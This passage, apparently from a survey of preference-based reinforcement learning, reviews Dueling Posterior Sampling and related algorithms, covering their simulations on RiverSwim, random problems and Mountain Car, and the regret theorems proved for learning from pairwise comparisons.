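A policy's chance of being selected equals its posterior probability of being the best one. Consider the steps A and B again, and suppose the agent can choose freely between them, so that the best policy is either AAA or BBB. After one answer in favour of AAA over ABB, label regression on differences gives a 68% probability that A is worth more than B. Two independent draws then produce these pairs:

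| Pair of runs | After 1 answer | After 10 unanimous answers |
|---|---|---|
| AAA and AAA | 46% | 89% |
| AAA and BBB | 43% | 11% |
| BBB and BBB | 10% | 0.3% |

While the agent is uncertain, it often compares the two policies. As evidence accumulates, it mostly runs the better one, and nobody has to decide when exploration should stop. If it always ran the policy with the highest estimated return, both runs would use AAA from the start and it would never test BBB.

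The table also shows that after one answer, more than half of the pairs consist of two identical runs, and asking a person to compare these wastes an answer. Identical pairs are less common when actions have random results, because one policy can then produce two different runs.

Drawing a complete reward function also keeps the agent's behaviour consistent within a run. In RiverSwim, an agent must swim against a current through a chain of six states to reach a large reward at the right-hand end. If it chose a direction at random at every step, it would choose "right" five times in a row in only about one of 32 attempts, and even then the current would often hold it back. If it draws a reward function with a high reward at the right-hand end, it keeps swimming right for the whole run. *(More) Efficient Reinforcement Learning via Posterior Sampling* reports that, in RiverSwim simulations with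 observed rewards, posterior sampling far outperformed UCRL2, an algorithm that explores by using optimistic estimates of whatever is uncertain.

In practice, the amount of exploration also depends on tuning. Novoseller and colleagues prove a regret bound for a version of linear regression that widens the posterior before each draw, but they left the widening out of their simulations because it made the agent explore too much. For the preference model, the best value of the covariance multiplier $\alpha$ was 0.01 in two of the three tasks, which gave the draws a tenth of the posterior's standard deviation.

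### Three simulated tasks

The simulations covered three kinds of task:

- **RiverSwim** has 6 states and 2 actions. Swimming left always works and leads to a small reward at the left-hand end. Swimming right often fails, but the best policy is to keep trying. Runs last 50 steps.
- **Random problems** have 10 states and 5 actions, and runs also last 50 steps. The transition probabilities come from a Dirichlet distribution with parameter 0.1, so most actions have few likely results. The rewards come independently from an exponential distribution, shifted and rescaled to have a minimum of 0 and a mean of 1.
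- **Mountain Car** has a grid of 10 positions by 10 velocities and 3 actions. Each run starts in a random state and ends at the goal or after 500 steps. Every step has a reward of −1.

In the first two tasks, the agent's own prior used $\alpha_0=1$. In the random problems, it therefore expected actions to have more varied results than they did.

A program compared the total returns of the two runs and added one of five kinds of noise. The last column gives the probability that the program chose a run whose total return was higher by 5, or by 50 in Mountain Car.

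| Link | $c$ in RiverSwim and random problems | $c$ in Mountain Car | Better run preferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic | 0.001 | 0.001 | 100% |
| Logistic | 1 | 10 | 99.3% |
| Logistic | 2 | 20 | 92% |
| Logistic | 10 | 100 | 62% |
| Linear | 100 in RiverSwim, varies in random problems | 1,000 | 55% (except random problems) |

For the linear link, $c$ is the inverse of the slope.

Novoseller and colleagues compared their method with two others, running each algorithm 100 times in each setting. The first, EPMC (every-visit preference Monte Carlo), is an earlier preference-based method that explores by taking some actions at random. The second, the 2013 posterior sampling agent, received the true reward at every step, so its performance indicated how well a preference learner could hope to do.

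They chose the settings of the reward models by average performance over 30 trial runs per candidate, using only the nearly noiseless labels. These were the winners:

| Reward model | Setting | RiverSwim | Random problems | Mountain Car |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear regression | Prior variance of a reward | 10 | 0.1 | 1 |
| Linear regression | Noise variance of a label | 0.25 | 0.01 | 100 |
| GP regression | Signal variance | 0.1 | 0.05 | 0.01 |
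| GP regression | Noise variance | 0.001 | 0.0005 | 0.00001 |
| GP regression | Lengthscale | 0 | 0 | 2 for position and velocity, 0 for action |
| Preference model | Prior variance of a reward | 1 | 0.1 | 0.0001 |
| Preference model | Covariance multiplier $\alpha$ | 1 | 0.01 | 0.01 |

The preference model's tiny prior variance in Mountain Car suits the length of the runs because it keeps the prior standard deviation of a 500-step return at 5 or less. With a variance of 1, that standard deviation could be as high as 500.

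### What the simulations found

DPS clearly beat EPMC with all three reward models, and it was competitive with the agent that saw the true rewards. The Gaussian process models often did best, although the differences were modest. DPS also worked in Mountain Car, where runs differ in length, a case the regret bound doesn't cover.

The comparison with EPMC puts each method at a disadvantage. EPMC assumes that both runs of a pair start in the same state, but runs in Mountain Car start in random states. Its random actions also reduce its reward throughout learning. However, Novoseller and colleagues tuned EPMC separately for every noise level, whereas DPS had to use the settings chosen for nearly perfect labels.

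Noisier labels usually made DPS worse. But in RiverSwim, most of the reward models did best with a logistic temperature of 1 rather than with nearly noiseless labels. Novoseller and colleagues explain that the agent has more trouble leaving the small reward on the left when the labels are nearly noiseless. The tuning favoured the nearly noiseless labels, so it can't be the cause.

*Preference-based Reinforcement Learning with Finite-Time Guarantees* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2020) gives an example that suggests why noise can help. One policy earns 1 in a tenth of its runs and nothing in the rest, and another always earns 0.01. The first has ten times the average return, but a person who compares one run of each and never errs prefers the first only 10% of the time. If the person instead answers according to a logistic link with a temperature of 1, the first policy is preferred 52% of the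 time, because the person is almost indifferent to a difference of 0.01 but usually prefers the better run when the difference is 0.99.

RiverSwim has a similar structure, because early attempts to swim right mostly earn nothing while staying on the left reliably earns a little. When the labels are nearly noiseless, they favor staying left as consistently as they would if its advantage were large. With some noise, the labels for pairs with small reward differences nearly cancel out.

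### What the Gaussian process contributed

These results provide little evidence that sharing information between similar states helps. The lengthscale was zero in RiverSwim and the random problems, so any advantage of the Gaussian process models in these two tasks came from how they treated the labels or from the tuning.

Zero is the right lengthscale for the random problems, since the rewards are independent and the states have no natural neighbours. RiverSwim does have neighbouring states, so a kernel might have helped the agent by spreading information along the river, or harmed it by spreading the reward on the left bank to the states next to it.

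Smoothness played a part only in Mountain Car, where every step has the same reward, so the assumption that nearby states have similar rewards can't fail. The task doesn't show what would happen if the reward changed abruptly. Novoseller and colleagues also didn't try any lengthscale below 1 for position and velocity, so the results don't separate the effect of the kernel from that of the per-run labels. They gave the preference model a lengthscale of 2 in an additional test, but only to see how it responded to different values of $c$.

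The tuning procedure would be hard to copy outside a simulator. It requires learning the task from scratch 30 times for each candidate setting and then measuring the true return, which a designer who relies on preferences can't do. Novoseller and colleagues found that DPS performed well over a range of settings, so a rough choice may be enough, but they tested this only with the nearly noiseless labels.

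The simulations also generated all the labels from summed rewards, so they don't test whether DPS would work with people who judge trajectories in some other way.

### Tests by other researchers

Xu and colleagues independently tested DPS, using the Gaussian process regression version with its default settings. One task was a 4-by-4 grid in which the agent moves right or down and can collect up to two rewards of 1/3. The other was a set of random problems with 20 states and episodes of 5 steps. They used only two to eight times as many episodes as there were non-terminal states, or at most 120 in the grid. They repeated each experiment 32 times.

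Xu and colleagues' method, PEPS, did better than DPS and EPMC in both tasks, and by more than two standard deviations in the random problems. In the grid with nearly noiseless labels, PEPS almost always found the best policy. Xu and colleagues say DPS explored almost at random because it needs good value estimates before it can explore efficiently.

PEPS learns a policy without estimating rewards, working backwards from the last step of the task. For each state, it steers the agent there, tries two different actions, and follows each with the best policy found so far for the remaining steps. The person then compares the two partial runs. This avoids most of the credit assignment problem, since the runs start in the same state and differ systematically only in their first action.

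The result is a reason for caution about using DPS with small budgets, but it doesn't show that DPS fails in general. Xu and colleagues scored only the final policy, whereas DPS is designed to earn reward while it learns, and they used settings that Novoseller and colleagues had tuned for other tasks. PEPS also needs a person who can judge partial runs, and it has to visit every state often enough to compare actions there, which would be laborious with Mountain Car's 100 states. With a temperature of 1, all three methods gave variable results in the grid. This isn't surprising, because even a run that collects both rewards beats one that collects nothing only 66% of the time.

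*Best Policy Learning from Trajectory Preference Feedback* keeps the DPS loop, including the Dirichlet and Gaussian priors, but aims only at a good final policy. Its algorithm, PSPL, starts from a set of existing comparisons and models the competence of the person who made them. One parameter describes how consistently the person answers, and another describes how far their idea of the rewards is from the true rewards. The second kind of error shifts all of the person's answers in the same direction, so collecting more answers doesn't average it out.

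PSPL also replaces the Laplace approximation. To draw a sample, it randomly ignores some of the labels, shifts the prior by a random amount, and finds the best-fitting rewards and transition probabilities. The spread of the estimates from repeated draws approximates the posterior.

PSPL had lower regret than DPS on RiverSwim and Mountain Car, and it produced images with higher final rewards in a text-to-image task. In the two control tasks, both algorithms started with the same 1,000 comparisons, but only PSPL took the simulated person's competence into account. That person was also close to an expert. The tests don't show how much of the gain came from the competence model and how much from the new way of drawing samples.

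In *Thompson Sampling in Online RLHF with General Function Approximation* (2025), the agent samples functions that give the long-run value of each action, so it doesn't need a separate model of the transitions.

### From simulated labels to people

Novoseller (2021), in *Online Learning from Human Feedback with Applications to Exoskeleton Gait Optimization*, tested DPS on a simpler problem without states or transitions. The agent repeatedly chose two of 1,000 options, each described by 3, 5 or 10 numbers, and received one label. DPS with linear or logistic regression performed well against two versions of Sparring, in which two bandit algorithms compete and each learns only whether its own choice won. Novoseller used the same DPS settings throughout but tuned the competing methods for each of the 12 combinations of dimension and noise.

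The thesis also includes human experiments in which the related algorithms CoSpar and LineCoSpar adjusted the gait of a walking exoskeleton. Users compared each gait with the one before and could suggest improvements, such as a longer step. In one experiment, three people each tried 20 gaits that differed in step length, and CoSpar settled on similar but not identical lengths for them. In another, six able-bodied people each tried 30 gaits while LineCoSpar adjusted six settings, including step width and pelvic tilt.

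These trials show that a Gaussian process can learn from real people's comparisons while they use the device. But the algorithms assign a single value to each gait, so the trials don't test credit assignment, and the published tests of DPS use only simulated labels.

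## What has been proved about learning from comparisons

Several theorems now guarantee that an agent that sees only preference labels will learn to behave almost optimally across a whole class of tasks, whereas simulations show only how an algorithm does on a few chosen ones. The theorems differ in what they assume about the task and the person giving the labels, in how quickly the losses shrink, and in whether a computer could run the algorithm.

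### Regret with two policies per round

Let $V^*$ be the highest expected total return of any policy, and $V(\pi)$ the expected return of policy $\pi$. Over $N$ pairs of runs, the regret is

$$\sum_{i=1}^{N}\big(2V^* - V(\pi_{i1}) - V(\pi_{i2})\big).$$

Suppose the best policy for carrying the cup averages a reward of 6, and the robot runs it alongside a hurried policy that averages 3. That round adds 2 × 6 − 6 − 3 = 3 to the regret. Some papers divide the sum by two, which changes only the constant in a regret bound.

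If regret grows more slowly than the number of pairs $N$, the average loss per pair shrinks towards zero. If it grows in proportion to $\sqrt N$, using a hundred times as many pairs cuts the average loss to a tenth. A *Bayesian* bound limits the average regret over tasks drawn from the agent's prior, while a *worst-case* bound holds, with high probability, for every task that meets the assumptions.

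### The theorem for Dueling Posterior Sampling

Novoseller and colleagues proved what they believe was the first regret guarantee for preference-based reinforcement learning. For a task with $S$ states and $A$ actions, the Bayesian regret of Dueling Posterior Sampling (DPS) after $T$ steps grows at an asymptotic rate of

$$S\sqrt{2AT\log A}.$$

The theorem assumes fixed-length runs, additive rewards and a linear link. It also assumes the reward model is Bayesian linear regression on differences, so it doesn't cover either of the Gaussian process models that often did best in the simulations.

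The first of the proof's three parts shows that the sampled policies converge to the best one. If the agent tried some action in some state only finitely often, the reward there would stay uncertain, and the agent would eventually sample a value high enough to make it try the action again. Novoseller and colleagues state that the sampled rewards themselves converge to the true ones. When all runs have the same length, however, comparisons can't detect a constant added to every reward, so the rewards can converge only up to that constant, which doesn't affect which policy is best.

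The second part fixes the distribution of the first policy and bounds the loss of the second. It uses the *information ratio*, a tool that Russo and Van Roy developed for posterior sampling in 2016:

$$\Gamma_i = \frac{(\text{expected loss of the second policy in round } i)^2}{\text{information that round } i \text{ gives about which policy is best}}.$$

If this ratio stays small, the agent learns a lot in any round where it loses a lot of return. Because the link is linear, replacing the second policy with the best one would raise the expected label by exactly the return lost, in suitable units.

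Let $I_i$ be the information from round $i$ and $\bar\Gamma$ an upper limit on the ratio. The loss in round $i$ is $\sqrt{\Gamma_i I_i}$, and the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality gives

$$\sum_{i=1}^{N}\sqrt{\Gamma_i I_i} \;\le\; \sqrt{\bar\Gamma\, N \sum_{i=1}^{N} I_i} \;\le\; \sqrt{\bar\Gamma\, N\, H(\pi^*)}.$$

The last step holds because the agent can't learn more about the best policy than its initial uncertainty, the entropy $H(\pi^*)$. A deterministic policy picks one of $A$ actions for each state at each of $h$ steps, so there are at most $A^{Sh}$ such policies and the entropy is at most $Sh\log A$. Novoseller and colleagues show that the ratio is at most $SA/2$ when the transition probabilities are known, and that its limit is at most $SA/2$ as the agent learns them. With $T=Nh$, the loss of the second policy is then at most $S\sqrt{AT\log A/2}$.

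The third part lets the first policy's distribution change too. Since it converges, the same limit on the ratio still holds eventually, and doubling the loss gives the theorem. (Here $T$ is the number of steps that each policy takes. Novoseller and colleagues define it as the total for both, which would make the same argument's bound smaller by a factor of $\sqrt2$.)

For RiverSwim, with 6 states, 2 actions and 50 steps per run, the bound is about $71\sqrt N$. In the units of the theorem, the linear link limits the loss on any pair to 1, so the total loss over $N$ comparisons can't exceed $N$, and the bound is uninformative for the first 5,000 comparisons. It is also asymptotic, so it doesn't guarantee anything at a particular number of comparisons.

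### Why the usual bandit proof fails

In a linear bandit, a learner picks an option with features $\mathbf{x}_i$, receives a noisy measurement of $\mathbf{x}_i^{\top}\mathbf{r}$, and pays regret for that same option. The standard proof limits the loss in each round by a multiple of $\sqrt{\mathbf{x}_i^{\top}M_i^{-1}\mathbf{x}_i}$, the learner's uncertainty about the option, where

$$M_i = \lambda I + \sum_{j<i}\mathbf{x}_j\mathbf{x}_j^{\top}.$$

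Any option that causes a large loss because it is uncertain also enlarges $M$ in its own direction, so it can't stay uncertain for long. The sum of the squared uncertainties grows only logarithmically.

With preferences, the agent incurs regret on both runs but learns only from the difference between their visit counts. In the earlier example of runs AAA and ABB, with $\lambda=1$, the squared uncertainty about the difference in their total rewards is 8/81, or about 0.10, after ten comparisons. The squared uncertainty about AAA's total reward is still 4.56, and it can never fall below 4.5, because comparing equally long runs doesn't reveal the level of the rewards. Summed over $N$ rounds, it is at least $4.5N$, which is useless as a bound even if the agent behaves perfectly.

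The problem gets worse as both policies approach the optimum, because the differences between their runs shrink towards zero and $M$ almost stops growing. The information ratio avoids this problem by directly measuring how much we learn about the best policy in each round.

Later proofs make the bandit argument applicable again by adding and subtracting the value of the policy run for comparison. Errors in the estimated rewards are then multiplied by differences between policies, and $M$ records such differences.

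### Bounds for a finite number of comparisons

In *Dueling RL*, Pacchiano, Saha and Lee (2021) replaced the asymptotic guarantee with one that holds after any number of rounds. They assume a logistic link and that each trajectory has $d$ known features. These features need not be sums over steps, so the person's judgment may depend on the order of events, and the best policy may have to remember earlier events. One version of the algorithm is given the transition probabilities, and another learns them.

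Nobody knows how to run this kind of algorithm efficiently. It explores by looking for policies whose features differ in the most uncertain direction. Dynamic programming can't maximise that uncertainty, because it is the length of a vector for the whole run rather than a sum of contributions from each step. Searching through all policies is infeasible even for RiverSwim, which has $2^{300}$ (about $10^{90}$) deterministic policies.

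Wu and Sun (2023), in *Making RL with Preference-based Feedback Efficient via Randomization*, solved this problem by adding Gaussian noise to the estimated step rewards. Each step still has its own reward, so ordinary dynamic programming can find the best policy for the noisy rewards. Their algorithm was the first to combine a sublinear worst-case regret bound with a polynomial running time. It assumes that the rewards and transition probabilities are linear in $d$ known features of each state-action pair. Any task with finitely many states and actions meets this assumption if each pair has its own feature, which makes $d=SA$.

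Each round compares the newest policy with the previous one, whereas DPS draws both policies from the same posterior. Wu and Sun argue that two runs of one nearly deterministic policy would be too similar for the agent to learn much from comparing them. Comparing successive policies also simplifies the proof. Each round's older policy was the newer one in the round before, so the total regret is about twice that of the newer policies.

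Wu and Sun's algorithm asks the person to label a pair of trajectories only if the gap between their returns is expected to differ by more than a threshold under two reward functions drawn at random from its current Gaussian. This expected difference is 1.13 times the standard deviation of the gap. A higher threshold saves labels but allows more regret, and Wu and Sun show that the algorithm's trade-off between the two is nearly the best possible.

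Schlaginhaufen, Ouhamma and Kamgarpour (2025), in *Efficient Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, drop the assumption about transitions. They assume instead that an existing reinforcement learning algorithm can find a nearly optimal policy for any reward function. Their method draws a reward function from a widened Gaussian around the best-fitting one, passes it to that algorithm, and compares the resulting policy with the previous policy.

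The table shows how the three regret bounds grow, ignoring logarithmic factors, as Schlaginhaufen and colleagues state them. As before, $\kappa$ is the largest value of 1 divided by the link function's slope.

| Work | Regret over $N$ pairs | Practical to compute |
|---|---|---|
| Pacchiano and colleagues | $\kappa d\sqrt N$ | No |
| Wu and Sun | $d^3\sqrt{\kappa N}$ | Yes, if transitions are linear in the features |
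| Schlaginhaufen and colleagues | $\sqrt{\kappa d^3N}$ | Yes, given a good reinforcement learning algorithm |

With one feature per state-action pair, RiverSwim has $d=12$. The factor $d^3$ is then 1,728, while $\sqrt{d^3}$ is only 42.

A second version of the method by Schlaginhaufen and colleagues collects many pairs of runs before asking for any labels. It then uses experimental design to choose the pairs whose differences add most to the determinant of $M$. The number of batches grows only logarithmically with $N$, so several people can label pairs at the same time. In a simulated task of balancing a pole on a cart, with labels generated from the true reward, this version did slightly better than asking about every pair and needed far fewer labels. This saving is not guaranteed in general, because in the worst case, regret of order $\sqrt N$ requires a number of labels proportional to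 $N$.

### Guarantees for the final policy

*Simple regret* measures only the loss of the final policy, so it suits problems where losses during learning don't matter. *Best Policy Learning from Trajectory Preference Feedback* bounds the simple regret of PSPL, the descendant of DPS that starts from existing comparisons. The bound assumes a finite task, a logistic link and trajectory features that add up over steps.

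Suppose a policy computed from the existing data falls short of the best return by more than $\varepsilon$ with probability less than $\delta_2$. After $K$ further comparisons, the simple regret is, with probability at least $1-3\delta_1$, no more than

$$\sqrt{\frac{10\,\delta_2 S^2Ah^3\ln(2KSA/\delta_1)+3SAh^2\varepsilon^2}{2K(1+\ln(SAh/\delta_1))-\ln(SAh/\delta_1)}}.$$

The bound shrinks roughly as $1/\sqrt K$. It also depends, through $\delta_2$ and $\varepsilon$, on the quality of the old data, including the competence of the person who supplied it.

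In a task the size of RiverSwim with step rewards between 0 and 1, no policy can lose more than 50. With $\delta_1=0.05$, $\varepsilon=1$ and $K=10{,}000$, the bound is 26 if $\delta_2=0.1$ and 2.7 if $\delta_2=0.001$. But when $\delta_2=0.001$, the agent already had a policy that was almost certainly within 1 of the best, and the bound only improves on that after about 80,000 new comparisons.

This guarantee applies to exact posterior sampling. The experiments used PSPL's faster approximation.

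### A kernel algorithm with a guarantee

All these bounds include the number of features, $d$, as a factor, so they don't apply to continuous states with a kernel, where $d$ is infinite. Pavlovic and colleagues proved the first sublinear regret bound for this case. They assume additive rewards between 0 and 1 per step, a logistic link, and two runs that start in the same state. The rewards and transition probabilities must also be smooth, as defined by the kernel.

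Their algorithm, PROSTO, repeats four steps:

1. Estimate the reward function from all the labels so far by penalised kernel logistic regression.
2. Draw two independent noise functions from a Gaussian process and add each to the estimated rewards, which gives two reward functions.
3. For each, work backwards through the task to find the best policy, using a kernel regression to predict the value of the next state and adding a bonus where the transitions are uncertain.
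4. Run both policies and ask which run was better.

The first step minimises

$$-\sum_i \log\sigma\big(r(\tau_i^{+})-r(\tau_i^{-})\big)+\tau\lVert r\rVert_k^2,$$

where $\sigma$ is the logistic function, $r(\tau_i^{+})$ and $r(\tau_i^{-})$ are the summed rewards of the preferred and the rejected run, and $\lVert r\rVert_k$ is a measure of size under which sharply varying functions are large. On a finite set of state-action pairs, $\lVert r\rVert_k^2$ equals $\mathbf{r}^{\top}K^{-1}\mathbf{r}$, with $K$ now the kernel matrix. The estimate is therefore the peak of the Gaussian process preference model with prior covariance $K/(2\tau)$. However, $\tau$ grows with the planned number of comparisons, so this "prior" doesn't express a fixed belief about the rewards.

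The noise in the second step has the covariance

$$\frac{\beta^2}{\tau}\Big(k(x,x')-\mathbf{c}(x)^{\top}(C+\tau I)^{-1}\mathbf{c}(x')\Big).$$

$C$ contains the prior covariances among the observed differences in return, $\mathbf{c}(x)$ contains the covariances between the reward at $x$ and these differences, and $\beta$ is the width of the confidence region for the rewards. The expression in large brackets is the posterior covariance of label regression on differences with noise variance $\tau$. PROSTO uses a preference likelihood for its estimate and label regression for the shape of its uncertainty, which it rescales enough for the proof to work.

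The agent has to use random noise because a fixed bonus would depend on the visit counts of the whole run, which the agent can't know in advance when transitions are random. With enough noise, the agent has roughly a one-in-six chance in each round of overestimating the advantage of the best policy over the one it runs for comparison. The proof shows that these overestimates happen often enough to prevent the agent from settling on a poor policy.

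### How fast the kernel bound shrinks

The bound depends on the *Matérn* kernels' smoothness parameter $\nu$. At $\nu=2.5$, these kernels favour functions that one can differentiate twice, and as $\nu$ grows they approach the squared exponential. Let $d$ now be the number of coordinates that describe a state and an action, and let $b=2\nu/d+1$. Up to logarithmic factors, the regret after $N$ pairs is at most of order

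$$\kappa\,\max\left(h^{2.5}N^{\,1-\frac{(b-1)^2}{2b(b+1)}},\; h^{3}N^{\,1-\frac{b-1}{2(b+1)}}\right).$$

The first term has the larger exponent, so it dominates when $N$ is large. With two coordinates and $\nu=2.5$, $b$ is 3.5 and the exponent is $1-6.25/31.5\approx0.80$. With ten coordinates, $b$ is 1.5 and the exponent is $1-0.25/7.5\approx0.97$. The last column of the table shows the factor by which $N$ must grow to halve the bound on the average loss. For a bound proportional to $\sqrt N$, that factor would be 4.

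| Coordinates | $b$ | Leading exponent | Increase in $N$ to halve the average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 0.70 | 10 times |
| 2 | 3.5 | 0.80 | 33 times |
| 3 | 2.67 | 0.86 | 132 times |
| 5 | 2 | 0.92 | 4,096 times |
| 10 | 1.5 | 0.97 | about a billion times |

Mountain Car, with position, velocity and action, would be in the third row. A robot arm with several joints would be beyond the last.

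These exponents are large partly because each label is only one bit, and partly because the agent must also learn the transitions. To plan, the agent must predict the value of the next state, but it estimates the value function from the same data. The proof therefore requires predictions that are accurate for every value function the agent might produce, and the number of meaningfully different value functions grows very rapidly as $b$ approaches 1. If the agent knew the transitions, the remaining terms of the proof could be tuned to give the second exponent, which is 0.72 for two coordinates and 0.90 for ten.

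Agents that see the reward of every step face the same difficulty with transitions. Pavlovic and colleagues know of only one algorithm for that easier problem with sublinear regret for all Matérn kernels, and it is unclear whether that algorithm can run in polynomial time, as PROSTO can. It is an open question whether PROSTO's exponent is the best possible for preferences. The methods that give optimal rates for simpler kernel problems divide the space into small regions, but an agent can't tell in advance which regions a run will pass through.

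### The cost of a flat link

The factor $\kappa$ can matter more than the exponent. With a logistic link and step rewards between 0 and 1, two runs of $h$ steps can differ by as much as $h$, and the curve is flattest there. This gives

$$\kappa = 2+e^{h}+e^{-h}.$$

| Steps per run | $\kappa$ | $\sqrt\kappa$ |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 22 | 4.7 |
| 10 | 22,028 | 148 |
| 50 | $5\times10^{21}$ | $7\times10^{10}$ |

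The kernel bound is proportional to $\kappa$, whereas the bounds of Wu and Sun and of Schlaginhaufen and colleagues are proportional to $\sqrt\kappa$. If we ignore constants and logarithms, the kernel bound for two coordinates and runs of three steps falls below the largest possible regret only after about 24 billion comparisons. For runs of ten steps, it takes about $3\times10^{29}$ comparisons. The theorem shows that the agent eventually learns, but it can't help a designer decide how many labels to buy.

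Rescaling every return to lie between 0 and 1 reduces $\kappa$ to 5.1, but it assumes that the person prefers the best possible run to the worst only 73% of the time. The linear link in the DPS theorem similarly avoids $\kappa$ by requiring noisy answers when runs are long. The bounds thus get worse as the person becomes more reliable, which probably reflects the method of proof more than the difficulty of learning. They use the curve's smallest slope in every round, although the gaps in return shrink as the policies improve. Kayal and colleagues avoided most of this increase in the bound for single options.

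### What is missing for Gaussian process label regression

No published theorem bounds the regret of DPS with Gaussian process label regression. However, the proof of the DPS theorem for linear regression should carry over with few changes to the difference version if the link is linear, the number of state-action pairs is finite, and $K$ is invertible. Writing $\mathbf{r}=K^{1/2}\mathbf{w}$ turns the Gaussian process prior on $\mathbf{r}$ into an independent prior on $\mathbf{w}$ and replaces $\mathbf{x}$ with $K^{1/2}\mathbf{x}$, which gives the linear regression that the theorem already covers.

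Such a result still wouldn't show that the kernel helps. The limit $SA/2$ depends on the total number of state-action pairs, and the limit $Sh\log A$ is the entropy when every policy is equally likely to be the best. A smooth prior lowers the true entropy by making many policies implausible, but these limits stay the same. *Minimax-Optimality of Posterior Sampling for Reinforcement Learning* (Goo and Hong, 2026) describes a related weakness of information-ratio proofs. Taking the worst case of the ratio and of the entropy separately can combine values from two different priors, which makes the result much looser than it would be for any single prior.

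The simulations used the per-trajectory version, for which even the first part of the proof is missing. Novoseller and colleagues conjecture that their method extends to any reward model that converges to the truth. But each run's label depends on the run it is compared with, so a proof would have to show that continued exploration corrects the resulting errors. With a logistic link function, both versions can also converge to the wrong ranking, as in the example where regression ranked C above A, so a theorem would have to restrict which runs the agent compares.

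The Gaussian process preference model has no regret bound within DPS either. PROSTO uses a closely related estimate, but its noise is much larger than that of the tuned posterior draws in the simulations. PROSTO's theorem also requires a smoother reward than the model assumes. A function drawn from a Gaussian process with a Matérn kernel is almost always too rough to meet this requirement.

Much more is known when the agent sees the reward of every step. For this setting, Goo and Hong prove that plain posterior sampling has Bayesian regret of order $\sqrt{SAh^3N}$, up to logarithmic factors and a term that hardly grows with $N$. No algorithm can improve on this rate across all priors. The result holds for any correlations among rewards and transitions, so it covers smooth priors as long as the rewards stay between 0 and 1.

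Goo and Hong's proof relies on sampling a task from the exact posterior, so that the sampled task and the true task have the same distribution given the data. Label regression doesn't have this property even with the right prior, because it treats a two-valued label as a Gaussian measurement. Sampling from the exact posterior of a preference likelihood would restore the property. The proof would still need a new way to control the reward errors, because it currently does this by averaging the rewards observed at each state and action.
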